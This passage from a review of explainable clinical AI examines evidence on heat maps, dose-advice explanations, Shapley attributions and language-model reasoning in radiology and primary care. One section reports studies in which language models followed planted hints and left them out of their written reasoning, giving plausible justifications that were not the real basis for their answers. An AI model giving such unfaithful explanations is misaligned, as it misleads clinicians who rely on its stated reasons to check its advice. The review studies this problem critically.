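| Melanoma, 2025 | Not tested | 79.9% | 82.7% | Unknown | 2.8 |

Most of the 2024 melanoma system's gain over unaided reading came with its predictions, so comparing explained AI only with unaided reading overstates the benefit of the explanations. The reviewers count the neurosurgeons' study as a positive result, although they note elsewhere that the heat maps added no significant improvement.

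Several other studies in the review also leave unclear whether the explanations made a difference. Two small ones, with nine and four clinicians, reported gains in before-and-after designs. If the first reading was unaided, those gains can't be attributed to the explanations, because the predictions alone might have produced them. In an emergency department study, 45 physicians received predictions and heat maps together for COVID-19 X-rays and did not change their diagnoses. That result can't be attributed to the heat maps either, since predictions alone might have worked better or just as badly.

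Comparisons with unexplained AI are less favourable. Adding coloured maps to AI predictions did not improve the accuracy of 16 orthopaedists. In a breast cancer study, 28 clinicians made less accurate diagnoses with more detailed explanations than with the simplest AI display. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review that looked beyond imaging, included 13 studies of explained AI and performance. Five reported an improvement, six found no effect, and two found that clinicians did worse than with unexplained AI.

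The imaging reviewers are more hopeful about explanations based on clinical concepts, which the melanoma system uses, but their evidence comes from only six studies, some very small. Seven radiologists scored prostate scans more accurately with such explanations, and five gastroenterologists preferred them to heat maps. The 2024 melanoma study tested this type of explanation with 116 clinicians and found no clear gain over AI without explanations.

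More trust doesn't show that decisions are safer either. Only six of the 51 imaging studies explicitly tested whether explanations stopped clinicians from accepting bad predictions. Two found that they did, two found the opposite, one found no effect and one had mixed results. The two designs that worked were meant to make clinicians think, one by presenting evidence for and against a diagnosis and the other by showing similar past cases. The scoping review describes studies in which clinicians' trust fell after the AI explained incorrect advice, which is a better sign than a general rise in trust.

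Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, reviewed 82 user studies and note that researchers still have no agreed framework for evaluating explanations. For accuracy, at least, the necessary comparison is simple:

gain over no AI = gain from the prediction + gain from adding the explanation

A study needs a condition with the prediction alone to separate the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* had all three conditions, but only eight clinicians took part. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends adding a condition that shows the AI's uncertainty along with the explanation, and recording when clinicians override the AI. Participants should also complete the conditions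 in random order, or work in separate groups, so that improvement from practice isn't mistaken for a benefit of the explanation.

### How much an explanation could add

In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) calculate the most an explanation could improve a decision. They imagine an ideal decision-maker who knows how often each piece of evidence occurs with each condition and always chooses the action with the highest expected value.

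In their medical example, a doctor decides whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy is worth 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. Leaving the patient alone is worth a fixed amount ε between 0 and 1. The ideal doctor orders a biopsy whenever the probability of disease is greater than ε.

Suppose that 20 of 100 patients have the disease and ε is 0.25. With no information about individual patients, the best policy is to biopsy nobody, for an average value of 0.25. Now suppose that an X-ray identifies 25 patients with a 60% risk, while the other 75 have a risk of about 7%. The ideal doctor biopsies only the first group:

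(25 × 0.60 + 75 × 0.25) / 100 = 0.34

The X-ray is therefore worth 0.09 per patient. If software then adds a heat map, the ideal doctor still scores 0.34. The software computes the map from the X-ray and the prediction, so the map can't contain any information about the disease that they lack:

best value with image, prediction and explanation = best value with image and prediction

The prediction adds nothing for this doctor either, if the doctor can see everything the model used. Real doctors can't extract all the information in an image, and an explanation can help them only by supplying some of what they miss. Its largest possible benefit is the difference between how well they already decide and how well anyone could decide with the same information.

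Guo and colleagues recommend estimating this gap before testing an explanation on people. Using hospital records and chest X-rays, with ε set at 0.5, they found that ideal use of the information would improve on the no-information policy by about 0.12, or a quarter. The explanations by themselves contained little of that information. Showing a similar or contrasting patient conveyed more of it than did two common methods that score each input's influence. The doctors' decisions were simulated from radiology reports, so the example doesn't measure how real doctors respond.

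Clinicians in the 2024 melanoma study would have scored about 81% if they had copied the AI every time, 8.7 points more than they averaged with the AI's help but no explanations. Adding explanations raised their average by 0.9 points. Copying would still be a poor policy in a clinic, because the AI may be less accurate there. The 2025 version scored 86.5% on images from its usual sources but 76.9% on images from a clinic left out of its training. A useful explanation would help a dermatologist recognise which lesions the AI had misclassified.

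Guo and colleagues also reanalysed two experiments outside medicine. In one, people judged whether product reviews were positive. The explanations contained almost no information that people weren't already using, and accuracy changed by no more than two percentage points. In the other, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, which they did badly without help. Highlighting the words that had influenced the model raised their accuracy by 10 points, compared with 7 for highlighting random words, and the confidence intervals overlapped widely.

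Neither melanoma study had a placebo control, such as a group shown randomly placed outlines that explain nothing. Dermatologists in the 2025 study looked around more when explanations were present, so some of the 2.8-point gain may have come from a longer look at the lesion rather than from the features themselves. Adding such a group would let researchers measure how much each contributed.

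## Explained drug-dose advice in hospital

Researchers can't check a drug dose the way the melanoma researchers could check every diagnosis against a biopsy, because doctors never learn how the same patient would have fared on a different dose. Studies of dosing advice therefore measure other things, such as how much the advice changes the dose doctors prescribe, or whether doctors block a dose that experts consider dangerous.

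### Fluids and vasopressors in sepsis

Sepsis can make blood vessels widen and leak, which lowers blood pressure and leaves the organs with too little blood. Doctors give fluid through a drip to refill the vessels, and vasopressors, usually noradrenaline, to narrow them. Too much fluid can build up in the lungs, and too much vasopressor can deprive tissues of blood. When fluids alone cannot maintain blood pressure, the patient is in septic shock. More than 40% of these patients die in hospital, according to *Artificial intelligence in health care*.

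The Society of Critical Care Medicine's international *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) suggest at least 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours, which is at least 2.1 litres for a person weighing 70 kg. If the organs still receive too little blood after that, the guidelines support either liberal or restrictive use of fluid, depending on the patient and the hospital. They rate the evidence for both suggestions as low-certainty. *Precision fluid therapy in sepsis* points out that the guidelines set no target volume beyond the initial estimate.

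Large trials have not settled the matter. *Australasian Resuscitation In Sepsis Evaluation*, the protocol for a new trial, describes a Scandinavian trial in which restricting fluids did not reduce deaths at 90 days compared with standard care. Two competent doctors can therefore prescribe quite different doses for the same patient.

### How the AI Clinician chooses a dose

Some AI tools forecast how much fluid a patient will need or estimate whether more fluid would help, as *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* explains. Others recommend the dose itself. The best known of these is the AI Clinician, which researchers at Imperial College London introduced in 2018. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program works out which actions lead to the greatest reward in the long run. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, in *The Artificial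 Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, built it from the records of 17,083 intensive care admissions:

1. They cut each record into four-hour blocks and sorted the blocks into 750 groups of similar measurements, called states.
2. They divided the doses of fluid and vasopressor into five levels each, which gives 25 combinations.
3. They gave the program a reward if the patient was alive after 90 days and a penalty if not.
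4. They estimated how often each combination led from one state to another, and had the program find the combination with the highest expected reward in each state.

In simplified form, the last step uses this calculation:

value of a dose = sum over next states of (chance of reaching the state × value of the state)

Suppose a low dose of vasopressor gives a 70% chance of reaching a state worth 80 points and a 30% chance of reaching one worth 20, for an expected value of 62. If a high dose gives an even chance of either state, its expected value is 50, so the program recommends the low dose.

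The program learns the effect of each dose from old records, without being given the correct dose. Doctors give the most vasopressor to the sickest patients, which makes the effect of a dose hard to separate from the effect of the illness. The program can correct for this only to the extent that its 48 variables capture how sick each patient was. The pneumonia model learned its false asthma rule from records that mixed treatment and risk in a similar way.

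Komorowski and colleagues tested the system on 79,073 admissions to other American intensive care units. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched those the AI would have recommended. This is weak evidence that the AI's doses are better. Patients in these units received vasopressors only 17% of the time, so many of those whose doses matched may have needed none and been likely to survive anyway. The AI would have recommended vasopressors 30% of the time. The researchers called for clinical trials of the system.

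### Advice with and without an explanation

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, tested how the AI Clinician's advice affects prescriptions. They recruited 86 intensive care doctors, who each prescribed fluid and vasopressor for 16 patients on a computer. The first four patients were for practice. For the other 12, a doctor saw one of four displays:

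- the patient's data alone
- the data and a graph of the doses other doctors had given to patients in the same state
- the data and the AI's recommended doses
- the data, the AI's doses and an explanation

Each doctor used all four displays, on different patients. Different doctors saw the same patient with different displays, so the researchers could compare their doses. The table shows how far, on average, doses were from those of doctors who saw only the data.

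| Added information | Shift in fluid (ml per hour) | Shift in vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 (P = 0.872) | 0.04 (P = 0.201) |
| AI's doses | 90 (P = 0.002) | 0.05 (P = 0.010) |
| AI's doses with explanation | 85 (P = 0.007) | 0.05 (P = 0.002) |

The AI's advice changed prescriptions, but adding an explanation did not make the change larger. The researchers counted a move of 50 ml in either direction as 50, and two groups of doctors would differ somewhat even without advice, so part of each shift is ordinary variation. The AI's recommended doses also differed from those other doctors had given, so the experiment cannot show that doctors trust an AI more than their peers.

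Doctors' doses became more alike when the advised dose was lower than they would have chosen unaided, but more varied when it was higher.

The explanation listed five variables, ranked by how close the patient's values were to the averages for the state the AI had assigned them to. A patient's potassium might match the state's average almost exactly while their blood pressure was well below it. Potassium would then head the list, although blood pressure matters far more to the choice of vasopressor. The list helps explain why the AI assigned the patient to that state, but not why it recommended one dose over another. Several doctors said the variables did not seem physiologically plausible.

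Doctors in training rated the explanations 2.22 out of 5 for usefulness, and senior doctors rated them 1.97. These ratings did not correlate with how closely doctors followed the explained advice, and Nagendran and colleagues conclude that such self-reports are a doubtful way to evaluate explanations. But the ratings could be accurate even without that correlation, because a useful explanation should sometimes persuade a doctor to reject the advice. To test the ratings properly, researchers would need to know which advice deserved to be followed.

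### Stopping unsafe doses

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) placed 38 intensive care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher who played the nurse. Each doctor assessed six patients with sepsis and prescribed fluid and noradrenaline for the next hour. The doctor then saw the AI's advice, with explanations, and could change the prescription. The researchers deliberately included some advice that almost any specialist would call dangerous.

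The researchers had written the advice themselves. It was safe for four of each doctor's patients and unsafe for two. The unsafe advice recommended far too much or far too little of one or both treatments. In one case, it was to raise the vasopressor sharply for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves whose blood pressure was already high. The doctors knew that the AI had done well on old records but that nobody had tested it on new patients.

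The researchers also asked doctors whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically. Doctors said they would stop 83% of unsafe recommendations (95% confidence interval 75% to 91%) and 29% of safe ones. The abstract's figure for unsafe recommendations is 92% because it also counts cases in which the doctor asked for a senior opinion. Doctors would therefore have let through about 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations, about six of them without asking for help.

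Junior doctors were more likely than senior ones to ask for a second opinion (70% against 28%). For one of the two unsafe recommendations, the nurse also made three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind. This worked in only 5% of cases, but both doctors who gave in were juniors who had been about to stop a dangerous dose.

A doctor can refuse an automatic dose and still let it influence their own prescription. After unsafe advice, doctors changed their vasopressor doses by 0.08 micrograms per kg per minute on average, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. Part of the reason is that the unsafe doses were further from what doctors had planned. To allow for this, the researchers calculated

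influence = (final dose − first dose) / (recommended dose − first dose)

If a doctor first chooses 0.20, sees a recommendation of 0.60 and settles on 0.28, the influence is 0.08/0.40, or 0.2. Safe and unsafe advice did not differ significantly in their influence. The doctors most influenced by unsafe advice also tended to ask for help, which might have corrected the dose in a real hospital.

Every doctor saw explanations with every recommendation, so the experiment cannot show whether the explanations contributed to the 83%. Nagendran and colleagues looked for indirect evidence in the doctors' eye movements.

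### Where the doctors looked

*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports results from the eye-tracking glasses that doctors wore in the simulation. The glasses produced usable data for 19 of the 38 doctors. The screen showed four explanations at once. The first described in words how much better the AI rated its dose than the alternatives, and the second gave the predicted change in short-term mortality after a change of dose. The third listed the five most important variables, and the fourth listed the three past cases that had most influenced the AI.

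Doctors looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations compared with 704 when it was safe. Individual explanations drew an average of 94 fixations when the advice was unsafe and 75 when it was safe. That difference could be due to chance, and the researchers calculated that 19 doctors were too few to detect a real one. The result is therefore not evidence that doctors relied on the explanations to recognise bad advice, but it doesn't rule this out.

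Doctors also did not look back at the chart, monitor or patient significantly more after unsafe advice. They had already examined the patient and committed to a dose, so an extreme recommendation may have looked wrong at once. If so, forming their own judgement first did more to protect them from following unsafe advice than anything on the screen.

The explanations are hard to judge because, for each patient, the researchers used the same ones whether the advice was safe or unsafe. They did this to keep the experiment simple, and they acknowledge it as a limitation. They therefore did not test whether a faithful explanation of a dangerous dose would have exposed the danger.

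As in the vignette study, doctors' opinions of the explanations did not match their behavior. They rated the explanations 3.2 overall on a scale from 0 to 4, but their ratings of each type did not correlate with how often they looked at it. Looking is an imperfect measure of use, though, because doctors can take in a simple graph faster than a paragraph about past patients.

### Judging advice without a reference answer

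Festor and colleagues tested only extreme doses, so they didn't have to decide which dose was best. The three doctors on the research team designed the cases, and colleagues who tried them out agreed with the labels "safe" and "unsafe" 93% of the time. This approach works for gross errors, but it can't show how doctors would respond to a dose that was a third too high, which many would dislike but few would call dangerous. A working system would probably make such smaller errors more often than gross ones.

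Researchers could instead measure how far the advice is from what most doctors would give. But a system like the AI Clinician is meant to improve on current practice, and this measure would penalise it for doing so. Festor and colleagues call this problem a "mysterious oracle dilemma". An AI might recommend unusual doses that save lives on average but are sometimes harmful, and its users would be unable to tell which doses were harmful.

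The same difficulty affects the 29% of safe recommendations that doctors stopped. Some of those doctors may have had good reasons to prefer another dose, so not every stop should count as an error. But frequent stops still have a drawback. If 5 of every 100 recommendations were unsafe and doctors behaved as they did in the simulation, they would stop about 4 unsafe doses and 28 safe ones, so only about 13% of the stops would prevent a dangerous dose.

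A randomised trial could compare deaths with and without the tool, so researchers would not need to define a correct dose. Neither the vignette experiment nor the simulation involved treating real patients.

### Dividing a recommendation among its inputs

A list of important variables is a form of feature attribution, which assigns each input a share of the responsibility for an output. Many developers calculate the shares with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings according to what each player adds. The variables take the place of the players, and the model's output takes the place of the winnings:

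share of variable i = sum over S of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of variables, S is any set of them that leaves out i, and |S| is the size of that set. The term v(S) is the model's output given the actual values of the variables in S and typical values for the rest. An exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1. If the variables are revealed one at a time, the formula gives the change in output when i is revealed, averaged over every possible order.

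A hypothetical model recommends insulin doses from only two variables, blood glucose and kidney function. The patient has high blood glucose, which calls for more insulin, and weak kidneys, which call for less because they clear insulin slowly.

| What the model knows | Recommended dose (units) |
|---|---|
| Neither variable | 10 |
| High glucose | 16 |
| Weak kidneys | 9 |
| Both | 12 |

With two variables there are only two possible orders, and each counts for half:

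glucose = ½ × (16 − 10) + ½ × (12 − 9) = 4.5

kidneys = ½ × (9 − 10) + ½ × (12 − 16) = −2.5

The shares add up to 2, the difference between the typical dose of 10 and this patient's dose of 12. But the share for glucose is an average of two effects, because high glucose adds 6 units for someone with typical kidneys and 3 for someone with weak ones. In an additive model without pair terms, high glucose would add the same amount for everyone. The calculation also grows quickly with the number of variables. Forty variables have more than a trillion possible sets, so programs usually estimate the shares from a sample.

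Even an exact attribution leaves out much of what a prescriber needs to know. The 4.5 units describe how the model responds to glucose, but are not evidence of what glucose or insulin does in the body. If the model learned from doctors' past prescriptions, a variable might have a large attribution only because it tended to accompany whatever the doctors were responding to.

An attribution also does not show that a dose is safe. If the model had recommended 40 units, the formula would still have divided the extra 30 among the variables. A prescriber might still catch some errors by checking the attribution, for example if most of the dose came from a mistyped glucose reading.

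A prescriber deciding between 10 and 12 units of insulin also wants to know how each dose would affect the patient's glucose, and how likely each is to lower it dangerously. Shapley values explain why a model recommended 12 units, but they don't predict what would happen if the patient received 10. That prediction would require a separate model of how patients respond to each dose. The mortality predictions in the sepsis simulation were meant to look like the output of such a model, but the AI was fictitious.

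### Correct and faulty explanations of insulin doses

*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) tests an extended Shapley method on a real system that recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. The method gives combinations of variables their own entries. For the invented patient, it would list +6 for glucose, −1 for kidneys and −3 for the two together, which again adds up to 2. The prescriber can see from this that weak kidneys reduce the effect of high glucose on the dose.

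Three experts reviewed the first explanations, and engineers added rules to discourage any that conflicted with medical knowledge. A panel of endocrinologists then judged 74.3% of the items fully correct, up from 52.5%. But the rules changed only the explanations, not the model that chose the doses.

In one published example, a patient's lunchtime insulin had fallen from 6 units to 3, and their glucose after lunch had risen. The original explanation listed this combination as a reason to give less insulin, which makes no medical sense, and the revised one listed it as a reason to give more. The researchers treat the first version as an error in the explanation, but it might have accurately reflected a fault in the dosing model. If so, the new rules hid the fault from the people best able to recognise it.

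Eight clinicians then chose doses for 40 cases, first alone, next with the AI's dose, and finally with the dose and its explanation. At least a week passed between rounds. Because there was no correct dose to compare against, the researchers used the recommendations of three endocrinologists as the reference.

| | No AI | AI's dose | AI's dose with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the experts' dose (units) | 1.14 | 1.01 | 0.89 |
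| Confidence (out of 10) | 7.18 | 7.79 | 8.49 |

The plain dose reduced the average error by 0.13 units and the explanation by a further 0.12. Neither step was statistically significant by itself, though the whole improvement, from no AI to explained AI, was. These figures don't support the sharp contrast in the researchers' conclusion that the plain dose contributed little to accuracy and that reasonable explanations could improve it significantly. Everyone also worked through the same cases in the same order of conditions, so practice may account for some of the improvement. The model had learned from experts' doses, so a smaller distance from the panel may partly reflect shared habits, and it doesn't show that patients would have had better glucose levels.

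In 10 cases, the researchers deliberately made the explanation faulty by shuffling the variables and their contributions, so that a fall in glucose, for instance, could appear as a reason to raise the dose. Experts checked that none of the shuffled explanations could pass for a rare but plausible case. The researchers left the AI's recommended dose unchanged and did not tell the clinicians that any explanations were faulty.

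The researchers combined accuracy and confidence into a single score of how much the clinicians benefited. With faulty explanations, the benefit shrank and sometimes became a loss, especially for junior clinicians. The researchers conclude that poor explanations can do harm, but report no significance test for this result and no measure of whether anyone noticed the faults.

The combined score for accuracy and confidence cannot show whether clinicians believed the nonsensical explanations or spotted the nonsense, because either could have lowered it. A clinician who believed one might have moved away from a good dose, while one who spotted the nonsense might have kept the good dose but scored worse for feeling less confident, although doubt was the right response. Reporting accuracy and confidence separately would have helped to distinguish the two cases, as would asking the clinicians afterwards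 whether the explanation had made sense.

Even then, eight people would have been too few for a precise answer. If none of them had noticed a faulty explanation, the result would still be compatible with up to about 31% of similar clinicians noticing. For the four juniors alone, the limit would be about 53%. More cases per clinician would help only a little, because a clinician who overlooks one faulty explanation will probably overlook others.

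Other experiments give some reason to worry about explanations. Nagendran and colleagues describe one in which explanations, whether good or poor, made the AI's advice more influential with people who were not clinicians. In another, on drugs for mental illness, explanations failed to stop clinicians from following deliberately bad recommendations.

The insulin researchers varied the explanation and the sepsis researchers made the dose wrong, but neither group did both. Nagendran and colleagues suggest an experiment with six conditions, in which doctors would see safe or unsafe advice with a good explanation, a poor one or none. It could show whether a good explanation helps doctors reject an unsafe dose, and whether a poor one leads them to reject a safe dose.

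## Written reasoning from language models in radiology

A large language model can give a diagnosis and the reasons for it in ordinary prose. A doctor who reads that a mass has a calcified rim can check the scan for one, which is easier than interpreting a heat map or a list of Shapley values. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such reasoning improves radiologists' diagnoses. LMU Klinikum (2026), the Munich university hospital where several of the researchers work, claimed in announcing the results that step-by-step explanations help doctors evaluate an AI's recommendations critically.

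### Four kinds of help with 20 cases

The participants were 101 radiologists from the United States, with an average of 13.6 years' medical experience. Each diagnosed the same 20 cases online, working from a short description and one or two CT or MRI images. The cases came from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, a multiple-choice quiz, but the researchers asked for answers in the radiologists' own words. They randomly assigned the radiologists to four groups:

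- 24 had no AI help
- 24 saw a single diagnosis from GPT-4, with little or no explanation
- 30 saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification
- 23 saw a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, known as a chain of thought

The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in the advice. They also prompted it separately for each format, so its accuracy differed between groups.

| Help | GPT-4's accuracy | Doctors' gain over no help, in points (95% interval) |
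|---|---|---|
| Bare diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| Ranked list | 65% for the first entry, 80% for the whole list | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) |

Doctors who saw the reasoning also scored 7.2 points higher than those who saw a bare diagnosis (interval 0.3 to 14.2), or about one and a half more correct diagnoses in 20 cases. They scored 9.7 points higher than those who saw the ranked list. Length can't explain that advantage, since the average list was slightly longer than the average chain of thought (209 words against 189).

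The advantage over the diagnosis alone is less certain than the advantage over no help. Its confidence interval almost reaches zero, and with groups of 24 and 23 people, a few unusually good radiologists could account for much of the advantage. After adjusting for experience, IT skills and similar traits, the researchers found it significant only at the 10% level. However, the paper prints identical figures for this comparison and another, so one set may be a mistake.

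Another adjustment, for decision time and for the length of the advice and the answers, reduced the gain over no help from 12.2 points to 4.6. This adjustment may remove part of the reasoning's real effect, because reasoning is long by nature and takes time to read.

### Did the reasoning expose mistakes?

Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning worked by helping doctors judge whether GPT-4 was right. They report how often doctors gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4, broken down by whether its diagnosis and its explanation were correct.

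| GPT-4's diagnosis | GPT-4's explanation | Bare diagnosis | Ranked list | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Right | Wrong | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Wrong | Right | 25.0% | 63.3% | No such cases |
| Wrong | Wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Doctors accepted GPT-4's wrong diagnoses 30.4% of the time when they saw reasoning, and 25.0% or 30.6% of the time when they saw only the diagnosis. The reasoning therefore did not help them reject more mistakes.

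Most of its advantage over the bare diagnosis came from cases that GPT-4 got right. Those cases contribute the following to each group's overall accuracy:

reasoning: 0.80 × at least 90.8% = at least 72.6 points

bare diagnosis: 0.75 × at most 90.1% = at most 67.6 points

The difference is at least 5 of the 7.2 points. It arises partly because the step-by-step prompt produced one more correct diagnosis in the 20 cases, and partly because doctors accepted correct diagnoses more readily when they came with reasoning.

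Doctors accepted correct diagnoses about equally often whether the reasoning was right (90.8%) or wrong (94.0%). The two figures come from different cases, so the small gap between them means little. If doctors had been checking the steps, faulty reasoning should have made some of them doubt a correct diagnosis, but there is no sign that it did.

A doctor who rejects a wrong diagnosis still has to find the right one. According to the paper, GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists, so the group that saw reasoning must have averaged less than 80%. At least 72.6 percentage points of that average came from the 16 cases GPT-4 got right. On the other four, these doctors rejected GPT-4's answer 70% of the time but must have been correct less than 37% of the time. Nearly half of their rejections, or more, must therefore have led to another wrong diagnosis.

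The evidence for the claim is stronger when the comparison is with the ranked list, whose first entry doctors usually accepted even when it was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look like a complete set and discourage doctors from thinking of others. But GPT-4 made different mistakes in different formats, with the list's first entry wrong in seven cases and the step-by-step diagnosis wrong in four. The list's wrong first entries may have been more convincing regardless of format. The researchers could have isolated the effect of format by writing the advice themselves, as in the sepsis simulation, and presenting the same wrong diagnosis in all three formats.

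In a repeat analysis limited to cases in which GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format, the reasoning no longer had a significant effect. Doctors scored 77.6% without help, 89.6% with a diagnosis alone, 94.0% with reasoning and 95.8% with the ranked list. These percentages are consistent with a subset of only eight cases, so the analysis could easily have missed a modest benefit. The high scores also suggest that GPT-4 was right on nearly all the cases, so the analysis provides little evidence about how well doctors catch its errors.

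In a regression on the full set of cases that adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, the odds of a correct answer were still about 1.7 times as high with reasoning as with a diagnosis alone. The adjustment doesn't account for which cases GPT-4 got wrong, but this result is the best evidence that the format itself helped.

The results fit a more modest claim than the hospital's. Reasoning may have made radiologists more willing to accept correct diagnoses but no more willing to accept wrong ones. That would usefully reduce under-reliance, but it isn't the same as helping doctors find mistakes.

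### Why the written reasons may not be the real ones

A language model writes text one small piece at a time, and each piece depends on everything before it. When the model writes its reasoning first, that reasoning becomes part of the input for the answer and often makes the answer more accurate. But the answer may not depend on the stated reasons, because the model could be responding to some other feature of the question and producing plausible steps that lead to the same answer.

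A language model's written reasoning can be an after-the-fact justification that omits what influenced its answer. As *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) recounts, Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that biasing features in a prompt could steer a model's answers without ever appearing in its explanations. In 2025, Arcuschin and colleagues found after-the-fact reasoning with ordinary, unbiased prompts too, at rates that varied widely between models.

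In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) ran similar tests on GPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, using 100 multiple-choice questions like those in American medical licensing exams. The models answered between 86% and 92% of the unaltered questions correctly. The researchers then added a hint naming one of the options as the correct answer. When the hint was false, GPT-5 chose the hinted option 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%. GPT-5 and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, while Claude mentioned it about half the time.

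The explanation is seriously unfaithful because it leaves out the sentence that changed the answer. Something similar could happen in a hospital if a referring doctor wrote a mistaken guess on a scan request. A model might repeat the guess and justify it with findings from the image, and the radiologist would mistake the result for an independent opinion.

Another test by Afolabi and colleagues is harder to interpret because clinical evidence overlaps. They asked each model to explain its answer, then blanked out, one at a time, the elements of the question that its reasoning had used. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer, which they take as evidence that the stated steps often do not drive the prediction. But a patient with five signs of pneumonia still has four when one is hidden, so a model that had used all five would probably give the same answer.

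Afolabi and colleagues add that removing steps improved predictions more often than it harmed them, meaning that the share of wrong answers that became right was larger than the share of right answers that became wrong. But GPT-5 had only eight wrong answers to begin with, and overall accuracy fell slightly for all three models when steps were missing. In a further test, the researchers tried to bias the models towards option B by making it the correct answer in every worked example. This had little influence on the models' answers, so there was little bias for their explanations to leave out.

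*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) reports that in clinical decision support, correct answers often had lower causal faithfulness than incorrect ones. It compares a model that answers correctly without faithful reasoning to a medical student who has memorised that elderly patients with sudden confusion usually have delirium. The student may do well in exams without being able to reason about a patient. The paper also found that a model can give consistent answers while its reasoning varies, so repeating a question is a poor way to check its reasoning.

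Researchers still disagree about how to measure faithfulness. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites one paper arguing that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning a hint, and another whose title states that the result depends on how researchers measure faithfulness.

Unfaithful reasoning can still be useful to a radiologist. If GPT-4 mentions a calcified rim and the scan shows one, the doctor has learned something about the patient, even if the rim played no part in GPT-4's answer. Marks on X-rays helped physicians in much the same way in earlier experiments. But the doctor cannot treat a sound argument as proof that the model reached its answer soundly. Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge that unfaithful explanations do little to help verify a model's reasoning.

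### Persuasive reasons from newer models

The radiology experiment used a version of GPT-4 from February 2024, which was nearly two years old when the radiologists saw its advice. A more accurate model should make fewer mistakes, but its explanations for the remaining ones may be more convincing.

AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a study in the journal *Radiology* by Jiyoung Song and colleagues at Seoul National University Hospital. Ten readers diagnosed 100 chest cases with help from one of two systems. GPT-5, working from radiologists' written descriptions of the images, was right 76% of the time, while the older GPT-4o, working from the images themselves, was right 27% of the time. AuntMinnie credits the difference to the radiologists' descriptions, but the model and the input both changed, so the study doesn't show how much each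 contributed.

The researchers scored the quality of each written rationale. With higher-quality rationales, readers had 21% lower odds of rejecting a correct suggestion but 71% higher odds of accepting an incorrect one. In one case, the AI mistook a solitary fibrous tumour of the lung lining for a synovial sarcoma. Its rationale scored 4 out of 5, and four of the five readers accepted the diagnosis.

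This evidence is only suggestive because the researchers did not assign good and bad rationales at random. A wrong diagnosis that fits the scan well is easy to defend in writing, but it would tempt readers even without a rationale. A better test would give one group a persuasive argument for a wrong diagnosis, another group a clumsy argument for the same diagnosis, and a third group only the diagnosis.

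More expert readers had 46% lower odds of accepting a wrong suggestion. AuntMinnie's *AI diagnostic aid helps novice MRI readers, but experts not so much* covers a brain MRI study by Severin Schramm and colleagues, in which accuracy rose most among less experienced readers and only marginally among expert neuroradiologists. The readers who benefit most from a language model may therefore be the least able to recognise its mistakes.

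A model's stated confidence is not always a reliable guide to whether it is right. In Song's study, readers worked with the AI more successfully when the model was more confident. But The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes a test on 200 cases in which several leading commercial models gave many wrong diagnoses with high confidence.

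### A live assistant in simulated consultations

Radiologists in these studies judged finished advice on a fixed set of facts. A family doctor has to collect the facts by asking questions, and an assistant that listens to the consultation could influence which questions the doctor asks. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) tested such an assistant with 13 family physicians in Madrid. One of the three researchers is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

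Each physician held 20 spoken consultations, 260 in total, with patients played by a language model. The model followed scripts from a set of 40 deliberately difficult cases. For each consultation, a computer decided at random whether the physician would see the AI assistant. The assistant transcribed the conversation, searched more than 1,000 clinical guidelines, and used GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to display possible diagnoses with brief reasons, along with questions to ask. Afterwards the physician submitted up to three diagnoses, which three other family physicians judged without knowing whether the physician had seen the assistant.

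Physicians included a correct diagnosis among those they submitted 74.6% of the time with the assistant, compared with 62.3% without it (12.3 points, interval 2.7 to 22.6). Their first choice was correct 57.0% of the time with the assistant and 47.8% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Physicians could not consult websites or reference works in either condition, so the gain over ordinary practice might be smaller. Consultations took about 11% longer with the assistant.

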